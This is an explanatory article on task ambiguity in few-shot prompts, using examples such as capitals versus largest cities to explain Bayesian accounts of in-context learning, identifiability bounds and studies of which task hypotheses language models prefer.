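# Task Ambiguity in Few-Shot Prompts: How Competing Task Hypotheses Make Predictions Unstable

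## What does it mean for demonstrations to fit several tasks?

A large language model is a program that takes a passage of text, called the prompt, and produces a likely continuation. In few-shot prompting, the prompt contains a few worked examples of a task, followed by an unfinished one for the model to complete. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that presented GPT-3, set much of the vocabulary. A zero-shot prompt has only an instruction in plain language, a one-shot prompt has one example, and a few-shot prompt has as many as the model can take in at once, which in 2020 meant roughly 10 to 100. The model's weights, the numerical settings that training produced, stay fixed throughout. In-context learning is what the model learns from the examples while processing the prompt.

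*The Prompt Report* (2024) reproduces the standard example of a few-shot prompt. The first line asks for a translation from English into French. Pairs such as "sea otter => loutre de mer" and "peppermint => menthe poivrée" follow, and the last line is "cheese =>". Each complete pair is a demonstration, and the unfinished line is the query, the new input the model must complete.

Without the line about French, the pairs still show what to do, but nothing in the prompt states the rule. Researchers call this unstated rule the latent task. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) defines it as a function from inputs to outputs, which the model infers from the demonstrations. The sea otter and peppermint pairs leave little doubt about which function the user wants, but many sets of demonstrations are less clear. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*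 (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) uses the term task ambiguity when more than one task is consistent with the instructions or examples in the prompt. Each of these tasks is a task hypothesis.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that prompts now consist mostly of system prompts, user instructions, skill files for agents and earlier conversation turns, which tend to describe a task instead of demonstrating it. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to its current Claude models, still counts examples among the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure. It also advises users to vary them enough that the model "doesn't pick up unintended patterns". These patterns are task hypotheses that the user did not have in mind.

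### Capitals and largest cities

*Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which the demonstrations Japan → Tokyo and France → Paris are followed by the query USA. A user who wants capitals and a user who wants largest cities could both write this prompt, but they would expect different answers.

| Country | Capital | Largest city | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
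| Japan | Tokyo | Tokyo | no |
| France | Paris | Paris | no |
| Australia | Canberra | Sydney | yes |
| Turkey | Ankara | Istanbul | yes |
| USA | Washington, D.C. | New York | yes |

For the ambiguity to matter, two things have to be true at once. The candidate tasks must agree on every demonstration in the prompt, and they must disagree on the query. For tasks $f_1$ and $f_2$, demonstrations $(x_i, y_i)$ and a query $x_q$, that is

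$$f_1(x_i) = f_2(x_i) = y_i \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad f_1(x_q) \neq f_2(x_q).$$

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, build their experiments on two requirements: the demonstrations must fit more than one task, and those tasks must give different answers to the query. If either requirement fails, the problem goes away. Japan → Tokyo followed by the query France is ambiguous but harmless, because Paris is both the capital and the largest city. In a contrasting prompt from Tong and colleagues, Australia → Sydney and Turkey → Istanbul rule out capitals, so the answer to the query USA is New York.

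A diagnostic demonstration is one whose output fits one candidate task and not its rival. Australia → Sydney is diagnostic because it fits only "largest city", and Australia → Canberra is diagnostic because it fits only "capital". Tong and colleagues call such demonstrations "identifying". One is enough to separate the two tasks. After Japan → Tokyo and Australia → Canberra, the answer for the USA should be Washington, D.C.; with Sydney in place of Canberra, it should be New York. A diagnostic query is one for which the candidate tasks give different outputs, as they do for the USA. Australia would work equally well as the query, since a country can be diagnostic anywhere in the prompt.

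Around forty of the world's roughly two hundred countries have a capital that is not their largest city, so a randomly chosen demonstration distinguishes the two tasks about one time in five. The probability that five random demonstrations all fail to do so is roughly $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$, which means about a third of five-demonstration prompts fit both tasks. The two tasks give different answers for only about one random query in five, so the ambiguity can affect the answer in about one prompt in fifteen. A test that averages over random countries would mostly miss the problem, though a user asking about Brazil, Canada and Nigeria would encounter it often.

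The table has only two columns of cities because somebody chose two tasks. Any finite list of pairs fits endlessly many functions, most of them implausible, such as one that gives the capital of every country except the USA, for which it gives Toledo. Tong and colleagues address this by assuming a finite set of tasks, each with positive probability before the prompt begins. Calling a prompt ambiguous therefore always means that it fits more than one task that someone has reason to take seriously.

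Even a serious candidate such as "largest city" can turn out to be more than one rule. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Regional population* (2026) puts Sydney at 5,638,830 people in June 2025 and Melbourne at 5,435,590. But Capuano, in *The top 50 largest cities and towns in Australia (2025 update)*, notes that Melbourne is ahead by 108,600 when measured by built-up urban area, mainly because that measure leaves the Central Coast out of Sydney. The demonstration Australia → Sydney therefore excludes "largest city by built-up urban area" as well as "capital city". "Best-known city" is another rival, which plausibly fits Tokyo, Paris, Sydney and Istanbul. It would diverge from "largest city" on a query such as Brazil, where São Paulo is the largest city but Rio de Janeiro is arguably more famous.

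### Verbs, reviews and three-letter words

Demonstrations can be ambiguous in grammar as well as geography. The past tense of "let" is "let", so the demonstration let → let fits both "put the verb in the past tense" and "copy the word", as does set → set. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, use such verbs as ambiguous demonstrations and pairs like make → made to separate the tasks. A query such as "swim" also distinguishes them, because the answer is "swam" if the task is past tense and "swim" if it is copying. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, had earlier tested models on a difficult set of examples that they designed to be ambiguous between two tasks.

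Wang and colleagues give several more examples. The pair menu → menu could be a translation into French or a copy, and Jupiter → Jupiter could be capitalisation or a copy. Copying fits any demonstration in which another task leaves the input unchanged. In another of their examples, university → 大学 is a correct translation into both Japanese and Chinese, whereas onion → 玉ねぎ is correct only in Japanese.

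The choice of examples can make a prompt ambiguous. Si and colleagues describe a prompt in which every text labelled 1 is a positive film review and every text labelled 0 is a negative restaurant review, so the label could follow either sentiment or topic. A positive restaurant review is then a diagnostic query, because its label would be 1 if the task is sentiment and 0 if it is topic. Tamkin and colleagues use the sentence "The duck is in the canyon", which mentions both an animal and an outdoor location, so its label could depend on either.

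Adding demonstrations reduces ambiguity only so far as it raises the chance of including a diagnostic one, on which the competing rules give different outputs. *Instruction Induction* (2022), a paper on getting models to put a task into words, pairs the input "The coffee is too hot" with the output "The, too, hot". The rule could be "words containing the letter T" or "words of three letters". An ordinary new sentence soon brings in a word like "dog" or "table", on which these two rules disagree, and five demonstrations typically resolved the ambiguity in that paper's tasks. The prompts that Si and colleagues tested had sixteen demonstrations each, eight per label, but were just as ambiguous as a prompt with two. Only a review that broke the link between sentiment and topic would have helped, and the experimenters had left all such reviews out.

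### Ambiguous inputs, wrong labels and mixed prompts

Three other defects of prompts look similar and have different remedies.

One is an ambiguous input to a clear task. Tamkin and colleagues give the sentence "the nurse handed the doctor her phone". Someone asked whose phone it is understands the task but cannot do it, because the sentence does not contain the answer. More demonstrations of how to resolve pronouns would not help, because the missing fact concerns this nurse and this doctor. With the query USA, the input is clear but the rule to apply to it is not.

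Task ambiguity is harder to distinguish from other kinds of ambiguity when a prompt has no demonstrations. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) study requests that allow several readings. Models often commit to one reading without indicating this, so they train models to list the readings with an answer to each. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the fragment "Albert Einstein was..." as an example, which could continue with "physicist", "German" or "wise". When the fragment follows lines that pair Tesla with inventor, Newton with mathematician and Curie with chemist, only the occupation makes sense. So, as a rough test, the ambiguity lies in the task if one more correct demonstration could resolve it.

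The test is only rough. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a language model, describes an awkwardly worded Russian question about crows, eggs and time. Without demonstrations, the model gave the number of eggs. After one demonstration, which asked for the year of Pushkin's birth, it gave the breeding season. After two, it gave the length of incubation, which was the intended reading. The input itself was ambiguous, yet the demonstrations changed the answer. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that demonstrations can affect how a model interprets an input as well as which rule it applies.

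A wrong label usually leaves too few tasks that fit the demonstrations, whereas ambiguity leaves too many. Japan → Osaka, for example, fits neither column of the table. In one step of their method, Wang and colleagues deliberately create an extreme case by shuffling the outputs among the inputs, so that Japan might be paired with Paris. The resulting prompts are uninformative about the task. But a wrong label can also fit another task. If a user who wants capitals mistakenly writes Australia → Sydney, anyone who sees only the prompt will see a correct, diagnostic demonstration of the other task in the table.

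Some prompts mix demonstrations of different tasks. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) built prompts from twenty demonstrations each of naming a country's capital, naming its continent and writing its name in capital letters, in random order. Each demonstration shows one task and no single task fits all sixty, whereas in an ambiguous prompt every demonstration fits every candidate task. Both kinds of prompt can leave a model with several plausible answers to the query, which is presumably why people conflate them, but a finding about mixed prompts does not automatically hold for ambiguous ones. Some prompts cannot be classified at all from their text. For example, only the person who wrote Japan → Tokyo, Australia → Sydney, Turkey → Ankara knows whether it mixes two tasks or shows one task with a mistake.

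### Ambiguous, wrong or unstable

Anyone can check whether a prompt is ambiguous by comparing its demonstrations with a list of candidate tasks, without running a model. Judging whether the answer is the one the user meant requires knowing the user's intention, which the prompt may not reveal. Testing whether small edits to the prompt change the answer means running the model several times.

These three questions can have any combination of answers. Suppose a model returns Washington, D.C. for the Japan, France, USA prompt, and still does so when Egypt → Cairo replaces France → Paris or when the demonstrations swap places. The prompt is ambiguous but the answer is stable, and it is correct if the user wants capitals but wrong if they want largest cities. Now suppose a prompt contains five diagnostic demonstrations of capitals, and the model answers Sydney for Australia. The prompt is not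 ambiguous between these two tasks, yet the answer is wrong and may be very stable. A model might also change its answer because someone replaced the arrows with colons, which need not involve task ambiguity.

The choice of edit also matters. Replacing France → Paris with Egypt → Cairo leaves both tasks possible, so the model has no reason to change its answer. Replacing it with Australia → Sydney rules out the capital task, so a model that switches from Washington, D.C. to New York has done what a careful reader would do. Simply counting changed answers scores a change the same way after either edit.

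## Why can one changed demonstration flip the answer?

Adding one demonstration, such as Australia → Sydney, can change the answer for the USA. The usual explanation treats in-context learning as a kind of inference, in which the demonstrations are evidence about which task the user has in mind. The effect of another demonstration then depends on what the prompt already contains.

### Inferring the task from the text

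The idea comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. A survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), credits them with first interpreting in-context learning as Bayesian inference, which means revising probabilities using evidence. They wanted to know why GPT-3 could learn from examples when it had been trained to predict the next word of ordinary text. Their answer is that ordinary text is coherent. A Wikipedia biography tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model that predicts such pages well has to infer early what kind of page it is processing. The same ability lets it complete "Marie Curie was" with "Polish" after seeing "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian".

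Xie and colleagues call the hidden property of a document its latent concept. In their mathematical picture of training data, a random process first draws a concept and then produces the words with a hidden Markov model, a chain of unobserved states in which each state depends only on the one before. The concept fixes the probabilities of moving from state to state. A language model that has learned this distribution perfectly does not settle on one concept when it completes a prompt. It averages over all of them, weighting each by its probability given the prompt. Tong and colleagues use the same average for a finite list of tasks:

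$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_t p(y \mid x_q, t)\; p(t \mid \text{prompt}).$$

The first factor is the probability of the answer $y$ to the query $x_q$ if the task is $t$. The second is the posterior, the probability of task $t$ given the prompt. Pretraining reduces a penalty for giving low probability to the word that actually comes next. With unlimited data, this average over tasks is the unique predictor that minimizes the expected penalty. The formula therefore describes an ideal model, and experiments are needed to show how closely real models follow it.

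A few-shot prompt, however, joins separate examples in ways that ordinary text rarely does. In a biography, "German" is rarely followed by "Mahatma Gandhi". Most of Xie and colleagues' proof deals with these awkward joins. They show that, as examples accumulate, the ideal predictor's top answer becomes the best possible one, provided that each example separates the true concept from every rival by more than the error the joins introduce. They measure this separation by KL divergence, the average amount, on a logarithmic scale, by which an observation from one distribution favours that distribution over another. Longer examples separate the concepts better, and both inputs and outputs contribute to the separation.

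GINC, a synthetic dataset built to test the theory, has five concepts and 1,000 documents totalling about ten million tokens (the word-like units that models read). Small neural networks trained on it predicted more accurately when prompts contained more examples or longer ones. In-context learning failed when the training data contained only one concept, when the transitions between tokens were random, or when the prompts came from concepts outside the training data. These failures are the most persuasive part of the experiment, because they suggest that the mixture of concepts matters, beyond exposure to many token sequences. However, the dataset is simplified and was designed to match the theory. Even on this data, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10–40%, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the theory, in which independent demonstrations provide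 the same evidence in any order.

### Updating the odds

With only two candidate tasks, odds are easier to handle than probabilities. Write $L$ for "largest city" and $C$ for "capital", and suppose that each country is equally likely to appear as an input under either task. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{p(L \mid \text{prompt})}{p(C \mid \text{prompt})} = \frac{p(L)}{p(C)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(y_i \mid x_i, L)}{p(y_i \mid x_i, C)}.$$

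The ratio $p(L)/p(C)$ is the prior odds of the two tasks, before any demonstrations. Each demonstration multiplies these odds by the ratio of its probabilities under the two tasks. Japan → Tokyo is equally probable under both, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

In an example with invented numbers, the prior is 0.9 for the capital task and 0.1 for the largest-city task, perhaps because lists of capitals are more common in training text. Each demonstration has a 1% chance of giving the other task's answer by mistake. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes no such mistakes in the answer to the query, so the probability of New York equals the posterior probability of the largest-city task.

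The odds of "largest city" against "capital" start at 1 to 9. The Japan and France demonstrations don't change them, so New York has a probability of 0.10. Australia → Sydney has a probability of 0.99 under "largest city" and 0.01 under "capital", so it multiplies the odds by 99. This brings them to 11 to 1 and raises New York's probability to about 0.92. Turkey → Istanbul multiplies the odds by 99 again, bringing them to 1,089 to 1 and New York's probability to about 0.999.

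Deleting either Australia or Turkey from this last prompt returns New York's probability to 0.92, so it remains the clear favourite. If Australia were the only diagnostic demonstration, deleting it would return New York's probability to 0.10 and change the answer back to Washington, D.C. A prompt can therefore identify the task even when its answer depends on a single demonstration.

With two diagnostic demonstrations, the answer survives the deletion of one, but a contradictory replacement can still flip it. If Turkey → Ankara replaces Turkey → Istanbul, the odds on the largest-city task lose a factor of 99 and gain a factor of 1/99. Sydney and Ankara cancel out, and the probability of New York drops from 0.999 to 0.10. A third diagnostic demonstration of largest cities would have kept it at 0.92. Correcting or corrupting an output can move the odds much further than deleting the whole demonstration,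 which is one reason claims about prompt sensitivity need to specify the edit.

The assumed error rate also matters a good deal. At 10%, Sydney multiplies the odds by only 9, which exactly offsets the prior and leaves the two answers tied. At zero, Sydney rules out capitals, however strong the prior. A stronger prior can also outweigh a diagnostic demonstration. With a prior of 0.995 for capitals and the original 1% error rate, New York reaches only about 0.33 after Sydney. Washington, D.C. remains the top answer even though "capital" no longer fits the prompt, because the ideal predictor in effect treats Sydney as a probable mistake. Adding Turkey → Istanbul would then raise New York to about 0.98.

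### Near-ties and small edits

Most edits to a prompt provide much weaker evidence than Australia → Sydney. Changing the arrows to colons, or rewording an instruction, might multiply the odds by 1.5 because the new format is slightly more common with one task than with the other. The effect on the answer depends on where the odds already stand. If $p$ is the probability of one task and $s = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ is its log-odds, then

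$$\frac{dp}{ds} = p(1-p).$$

This slope peaks at 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ and shrinks towards zero as either task becomes certain. Tong and colleagues use a more general formula, for any number of tasks, in their proof about instructions. With two tasks, it reduces to $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the edit's effects on the instruction's log-probability under the two tasks. Large sensitivity to a small edit therefore requires both a near-tie between the tasks and an edit that favours one of them.

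The table shows the effect of the weak edit, which multiplies the odds by 1.5, on four versions of the example. The tie in the second row comes from the version with a 10% error rate.

| Demonstrations | Probability of New York | Slope $p(1-p)$ | Probability after the weak edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, France | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Japan, France, Sydney (10% errors) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Japan, France, Sydney | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
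| Japan, France, Sydney, Istanbul | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.9994 |

The original ambiguous prompt, in the first row, is fairly stable. It would take six such edits, all pushing in the same direction, to make New York the favourite, because the prior favours capitals and the demonstrations fit both tasks. A user who wanted capitals would never notice the ambiguity, while one who wanted largest cities would get the same wrong answer under every rewording. An answer that stays the same when the prompt is reworded is therefore poor evidence that the demonstrations settle the task.

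The slope describes only small edits. Sydney shifts the log-odds by $\log 99 \approx 4.6$, and multiplying this by the starting slope of 0.09 predicts that the probability of New York rises by about 0.41. It actually rises by 0.82, because the shift passes through the steep region around the tie. Similarly, the first and third rows have almost the same slope and respond about equally to a punctuation change, but deleting France from one changes nothing, while deleting Australia from the other reverses the answer.

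### How often random demonstrations settle the task

An answer can depend on a single diagnostic demonstration, so it matters whether a prompt contains one or several. The earlier estimate was that one country in five is diagnostic. A closer count gives 38 of about 196, or $q \approx 0.19$, using the population of the city proper and including Taiwan and Palestine. Among $n$ random demonstrations, the chance that none is diagnostic is $(1-q)^n$, and the chance that exactly one is diagnostic is $nq(1-q)^{n-1}$.

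| Random demonstrations | No diagnostic one | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.92 |

With five demonstrations, the most common outcome is a prompt with exactly one diagnostic demonstration. Whether one is enough to keep the answer stable depends on which task the prior favours. If the prior favours capitals and the user wants largest cities, the prompt gives the right answer, but removing the diagnostic demonstration makes it wrong. If the user wants capitals, removing Australia → Canberra would lower the probability of Washington, D.C. only from 0.999 to 0.90, because the prior already favours capitals.

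These figures assume that people pick countries at random, which they probably do not. Someone who types the first few that come to mind may well write Japan, France, Italy, Spain and Egypt, none of which is diagnostic.

### When more demonstrations lead to the right task

Under the right conditions, adding demonstrations makes an ideal model settle on the intended task, and quickly. Tong and colleagues prove this for demonstrations drawn independently from a true task $t^*$ that belongs to a finite list. Every task on the list needs a positive prior probability. Their central condition is identifiability: for any two tasks $t_1$ and $t_2$,

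$$\mathrm{KL}\left(P_{x,y \mid t_1} \,\|\, P_{x,y \mid t_2}\right) > 0.$$

Here $P_{x,y \mid t}$ is the distribution of input-output pairs that task $t$ produces. The condition requires different tasks to produce different distributions of pairs, so that a typical stream of demonstrations from one task will eventually count against the other. The theorem then states that there are positive constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ such that, with high probability and for all sufficiently large numbers of demonstrations $N$,

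$$\left| p(y \mid \text{prompt}) - p(y \mid x_q, t^*) \right| \le \beta e^{-\alpha N}.$$

The gap between the model's prediction and that of someone who knew the task shrinks exponentially. This also holds for prompts with an instruction, even a wrong one used consistently, as long as small changes to the instruction's wording have a limited effect on its log-probability under each task.

The proof extends the odds calculation to many tasks. For each rival $t$, Tong and colleagues split the odds against the true task into two parts:

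$$\frac{p(t \mid \text{prompt})}{p(t^* \mid \text{prompt})} = A_t B_t.$$

$A_t$ combines the terms for the prior, the instruction and the query input, and it stays below a fixed limit $A_{\max}$ however many demonstrations the prompt contains. $B_t$ is the product of the demonstrations' probability ratios. By the law of large numbers, the average of their logarithms approaches $-\kappa_t$, where $\kappa_t$ is the KL divergence between the distributions of pairs under the true task and under the rival. Identifiability makes $\kappa_t$ positive. If we allow half of $\kappa_t$ for random fluctuation, $B_t$ stays below $e^{-\kappa_t N/2}$ once the number of demonstrations $N$ is large enough.

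The rate $\alpha$ is half the smallest $\kappa_t$, so it depends on the rival that most resembles the true task. The total posterior probability of the rivals is at most $(|\mathcal{T}|-1)A_{\max}e^{-\alpha N}$, where $|\mathcal{T}|$ is the number of tasks. Prediction error comes only from the probability that remains on these wrong tasks, so the same bound applies to the error, with $\beta = (|\mathcal{T}|-1)A_{\max}$.

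Putting the invented numbers into the theorem gives some idea of how useful its bound is in practice. With random countries and a 1% error rate, a demonstration contributes on average $\kappa \approx 0.19 \times 0.98 \times \log 99 \approx 0.86$, so $\alpha$ is about 0.43. If the true task is "largest city", the prior odds give $\beta = 9$. With five demonstrations the bound is about 1.06, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. With ten it is 0.12, and with twenty it is below 0.002.

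Even with ten countries, about 12% of random prompts contain no diagnostic demonstration, and in those prompts New York still has a probability of only 0.10. The theorem allows for such cases by requiring a "sufficiently large" number of demonstrations, but it gives no general threshold. It is therefore most useful for long prompts, while a typical few-shot prompt is short enough for luck in the choice of examples to matter.

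The bound also falls more slowly when two task hypotheses rarely disagree. Suppose that two definitions of "largest city" disagreed about one country out of 196. At the same error rate, $\alpha$ would be about 0.011, and reducing the bound by a factor of 100 would take about 400 random demonstrations, twice the number of countries. A single demonstration using the disputed country would reduce the bound nearly as much.

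A follow-up paper, *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026), separates the ideal predictor from the trained model. When the instruction appeared with the task in pretraining, the bound becomes $\beta e^{-\alpha N} + \varepsilon_M$, where $\varepsilon_M$ is the model's own approximation error. More demonstrations shrink the first term, but the theorem does not guarantee that they shrink the second. The paper also requires the average log-ratio to be finite. Error-free demonstrations violate this condition when the tasks disagree, but the violation is harmless because the first demonstration that distinguishes the tasks rules out the rival task entirely.

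### Demonstrations that never settle the task

All of this depends on where the demonstrations come from. Suppose a user draws them only from countries like Japan and France, whose capital is also their largest city. Every demonstration then has a ratio of one, so $B_t$ equals one for every $N$, and the posterior after two hundred demonstrations is the same as the prior. Within this pool the two tasks produce identical pairs, so their KL divergence is zero and the identifiability condition fails. The tasks may still be distinguishable in the model's training data, but the theorem doesn't apply because the user isn't drawing from the full range of either task. In the sixteen-review prompts of Si and colleagues, sentiment and topic always went together, so those demonstrations couldn't distinguish the two tasks either.

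The same case shows a problem with a simpler rule for combining evidence. *A Latent Space Theory for Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Jiang, 2023) assigns each message an ambiguity $\varepsilon$, an upper limit on the probability that its intention is not the true one. It shows that a model that has learned the language perfectly gives each reply a probability within $\varepsilon$ of the correct one. The worked example agrees with this result, since if the user wants capitals, the ambiguity is 0.1 and New York gets a probability of 0.1 instead of zero.

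Jiang also proposes that two independent messages with the same intention have a combined ambiguity of $\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2$. For Japan → Tokyo and France → Paris, that would be $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$, but under Bayes' rule the combined ambiguity stays at 0.1. Multiplying treats the two messages as having separate possible misreadings, but both are open to exactly the same one.

Xie and colleagues study a setting where the query comes from the same source as the examples. They argue that concepts that are hard to tell apart from the examples also tend to produce similar outputs, so choosing the wrong one might not matter much. This holds for another country from the Japan and France pool, where the two tasks give the same answer. The USA comes from outside the pool, and the two tasks give different answers for it, so choosing the wrong task makes the answer wrong.

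The choice of countries could also be evidence about the task. The identifiability condition compares distributions of whole input-output pairs, so two tasks could differ in which countries they tend to feature even where they agree on every city. If lists of largest cities favour populous countries, a run of populous countries would gradually raise the odds of "largest city", even if none of the outputs distinguished the two tasks. This would be real evidence about typical lists, but it could lead the model away from what a particular user wanted, such as someone who wanted capitals and happened to begin with big countries.

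When the inputs carry no such hint, a long prompt from the pool is no more stable than a short one. Replacing one pair with Australia → Sydney raises the probability of New York from 0.10 to 0.92, whether the prompt contains two pairs like Japan → Tokyo or two hundred.

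## Which task do models choose when two fit equally well?

When every demonstration fits two tasks equally well, their relative odds under Bayes' rule stay at the prior odds. A model's answer to a diagnostic query therefore reflects that prior, or whatever plays its role inside the model. Researchers have tested models from GPT-3 onwards this way. Many of the preferences they found are strong, and some differ from those a person would have.

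### Rules that fit but were not intended

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tested three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4) on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured cells before and after a transformation, then gives a new grid to transform. The designers built each puzzle around one simple idea, such as "inside and outside", but other rules can fit the same demonstrations. In the text version, a digit stood for each colour. The models had to give both a rule and an output grid.

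In one puzzle, the intended rule is to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the values that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This rule fits every demonstration and happened to give the right answer. In another puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number and remove the first two. This rule also fits the demonstrations, but it gave the wrong answer because the new grid was a diagnostic query.

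With text input, medium reasoning effort and no tools, o3 got 77% of the grids right, Gemini 66% and Claude 60%. People who saw the puzzles as images got 73%, but their rules captured the intended idea considerably more often than the best models' rules did. This comparison is a little uneven because the human study collected rules only for puzzles that people had solved. Gemini's tie-break suggests that part of the gap arises because writing colours as digits creates candidate tasks that someone looking at the colours would never consider.

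Newer models do improve when the demonstrations rule out competing tasks. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), a test of rule induction in text games, estimates the minimum coverage of demonstrations a solver would need to reliably recover each rule. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B received between zero and two times that coverage. On most tasks, their performance rose until the demonstrations were sufficient to identify the rule, then levelled off.

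Tong and colleagues compared ambiguous demonstrations with equal numbers of identifying ones. They drew two, four or eight demonstrations from a pool of ten ambiguous pairs or a pool of ten identifying pairs, and tested models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters. Identifying demonstrations gave higher accuracy on both of their tasks, and the gap generally grew with more demonstrations. The accuracy on ambiguous prompts is hard to interpret because it depends on whether the model's default happens to be the task the experimenters intended, so a different choice of intended task could have raised it.

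### Pictures with two answers

Images make such defaults easy to count. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) built images that support two answers, such as a photograph of one object with the name of another written across it. They asked vision-language models, which take images as well as text, "Which option best describes the image?" The question doesn't specify whether to go by the photograph or the writing, so the ambiguity comes from the wording rather than from demonstrations.

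Gemma-4-12B named the photographed object 93% of the time and InternVL3.5-8B 57%, compared with 67.5% for people. The rate ranged from 29% to 97% among Qwen3.5 models of different sizes. A user who knows how one model resolves an ambiguity therefore can't assume that a larger or smaller model from the same family will do the same.

Five solved examples rarely moved these preferences in the intended direction. The oddest result came from two pictures stacked one above the other. Without examples, Gemma-4-12B named the top picture 69% of the time. Five examples meant to steer it towards the top picture cut this to 8%, and five meant to steer it towards the bottom picture made it name the bottom one 92.5% of the time, so it mostly named the bottom picture either way. The model could tell the pictures apart, because it named the correct one every time when told directly which to name. The examples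 changed its answers substantially, but apparently not through the rule they demonstrated.

### A preference for simpler rules

Models might choose the simplest rule that fits. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Occam's Razor*. They trained small transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) from scratch, each on tasks from both a simple family and a complex one. The complex family could reproduce anything the simple one could, so data from a simple rule always fit both.

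In one experiment the output was a weighted sum of $d$ input numbers, where $d$ was 10 or 20. Simple rules used only the first half of the numbers, and complex rules used all of them. If a prompt has at least $d/2$ examples but fewer than $d$, rules of both kinds can fit it perfectly and still give different outputs for the next input. When a simple rule had generated the examples, the transformer's predictions were significantly closer to the simple rule's outputs.

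A preference like this can arise from Bayes' rule even when the two families start with equal odds. Deora and colleagues show how with sequences in which each symbol depends on the previous $s$ symbols. For a sequence $X$ of $T$ symbols from an alphabet of size $V$,

$$\log p(X \mid s) \approx \log \hat{p}_s(X) - \frac{V^s(V-1)}{2}\log T.$$

The first term measures how well the best-fitting rule with memory $s$ explains the sequence. The second is a penalty that grows with the number of adjustable probabilities. The penalty arises because a flexible family spreads its probability over many more possible sequences, leaving less for the one that occurred.

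For a sequence of 300 symbols from a two-symbol alphabet, a rule that looks back one step has two adjustable probabilities, and a rule that looks back three steps has eight. If both fit equally well, the penalty favours the shorter memory by a factor of about $300^3$, or 27 million. (The longer memory will usually fit chance patterns slightly better, which reduces this factor, but the shorter memory is still favoured.) The preference also depended on training, since transformers trained only on longer-memory sequences did not switch to the simpler statistics when those suited the prompt.

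The evidence is weaker for models trained on ordinary text. Deora and colleagues gave GPT-4 strings of five to seven bits whose label could be either the first bit or the majority vote of three chosen bits. When the examples fit both rules, GPT-4 followed the first bit on queries where the two rules gave different answers. When the examples fit only the majority rule, its answers agreed more with that rule. This matches a preference for simplicity, but the simple rule always used the first bit, so a habit of copying whatever comes first would produce the same result.

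The ConceptARC puzzles also complicate the idea that models choose the simplest rule. Sorting shapes by size and then by colour number is a longer rule than removing the top and bottom objects, at least in English. But in a matrix of digits, sorting may be simpler than finding "objects". The idea predicts an answer only if we know what counts as simple for the model, which is much harder to specify for GPT-4 or Gemini than for a transformer trained on two families of equations.

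### Sentiment or punctuation

Si and colleagues ran the most systematic test with ordinary text in January 2023. They used two versions of GPT-3: davinci, which was trained only to predict text, and text-davinci-002, which was further trained on instructions. Each prompt contained the sixteen ambiguous demonstrations described earlier. The test set had 1,200 items on which the two candidate features gave opposite labels.

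Their measure, h-accuracy, is the share of test items on which the model's label $f(x)$ matches a feature $h(x)$:

$$h\text{-accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{test}}} \mathbb{1}[f(x) = h(x)].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Because there are two labels and the features always disagree, the two h-accuracies add to 1. If a model labels 1,080 of the 1,200 reviews by sentiment, its h-accuracy is 0.9 for sentiment and 0.1 for the rival feature. The feature bias is the difference between the two h-accuracies.

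On film and restaurant reviews, both models generally had a strong bias towards sentiment over topic, length, final punctuation, capital letters and the presence of words such as "food". They differed on tasks with two pieces of text, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another or answering a yes-or-no question about a passage. On these tasks, davinci tended to follow shallow features such as word overlap, while text-davinci-002 followed the label that the dataset's makers intended. Averaged over everything except the sentiment data, h-accuracy for the standard label was 39.5% for davinci and 59.1% for text-davinci-002. The extra training given to text-davinci-002 may have included similar tasks, which would have raised their prior probability.

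As with capitals and largest cities, a strong bias makes a model's response to an ambiguous prompt predictable, even when the user meant the other task. When Si and colleagues included diagnostic demonstrations that favoured the rival feature, text-davinci-002's average h-accuracy for that feature rose from 30.5% to only 51.6%, whereas one or two such demonstrations were usually enough in the worked example with capitals.

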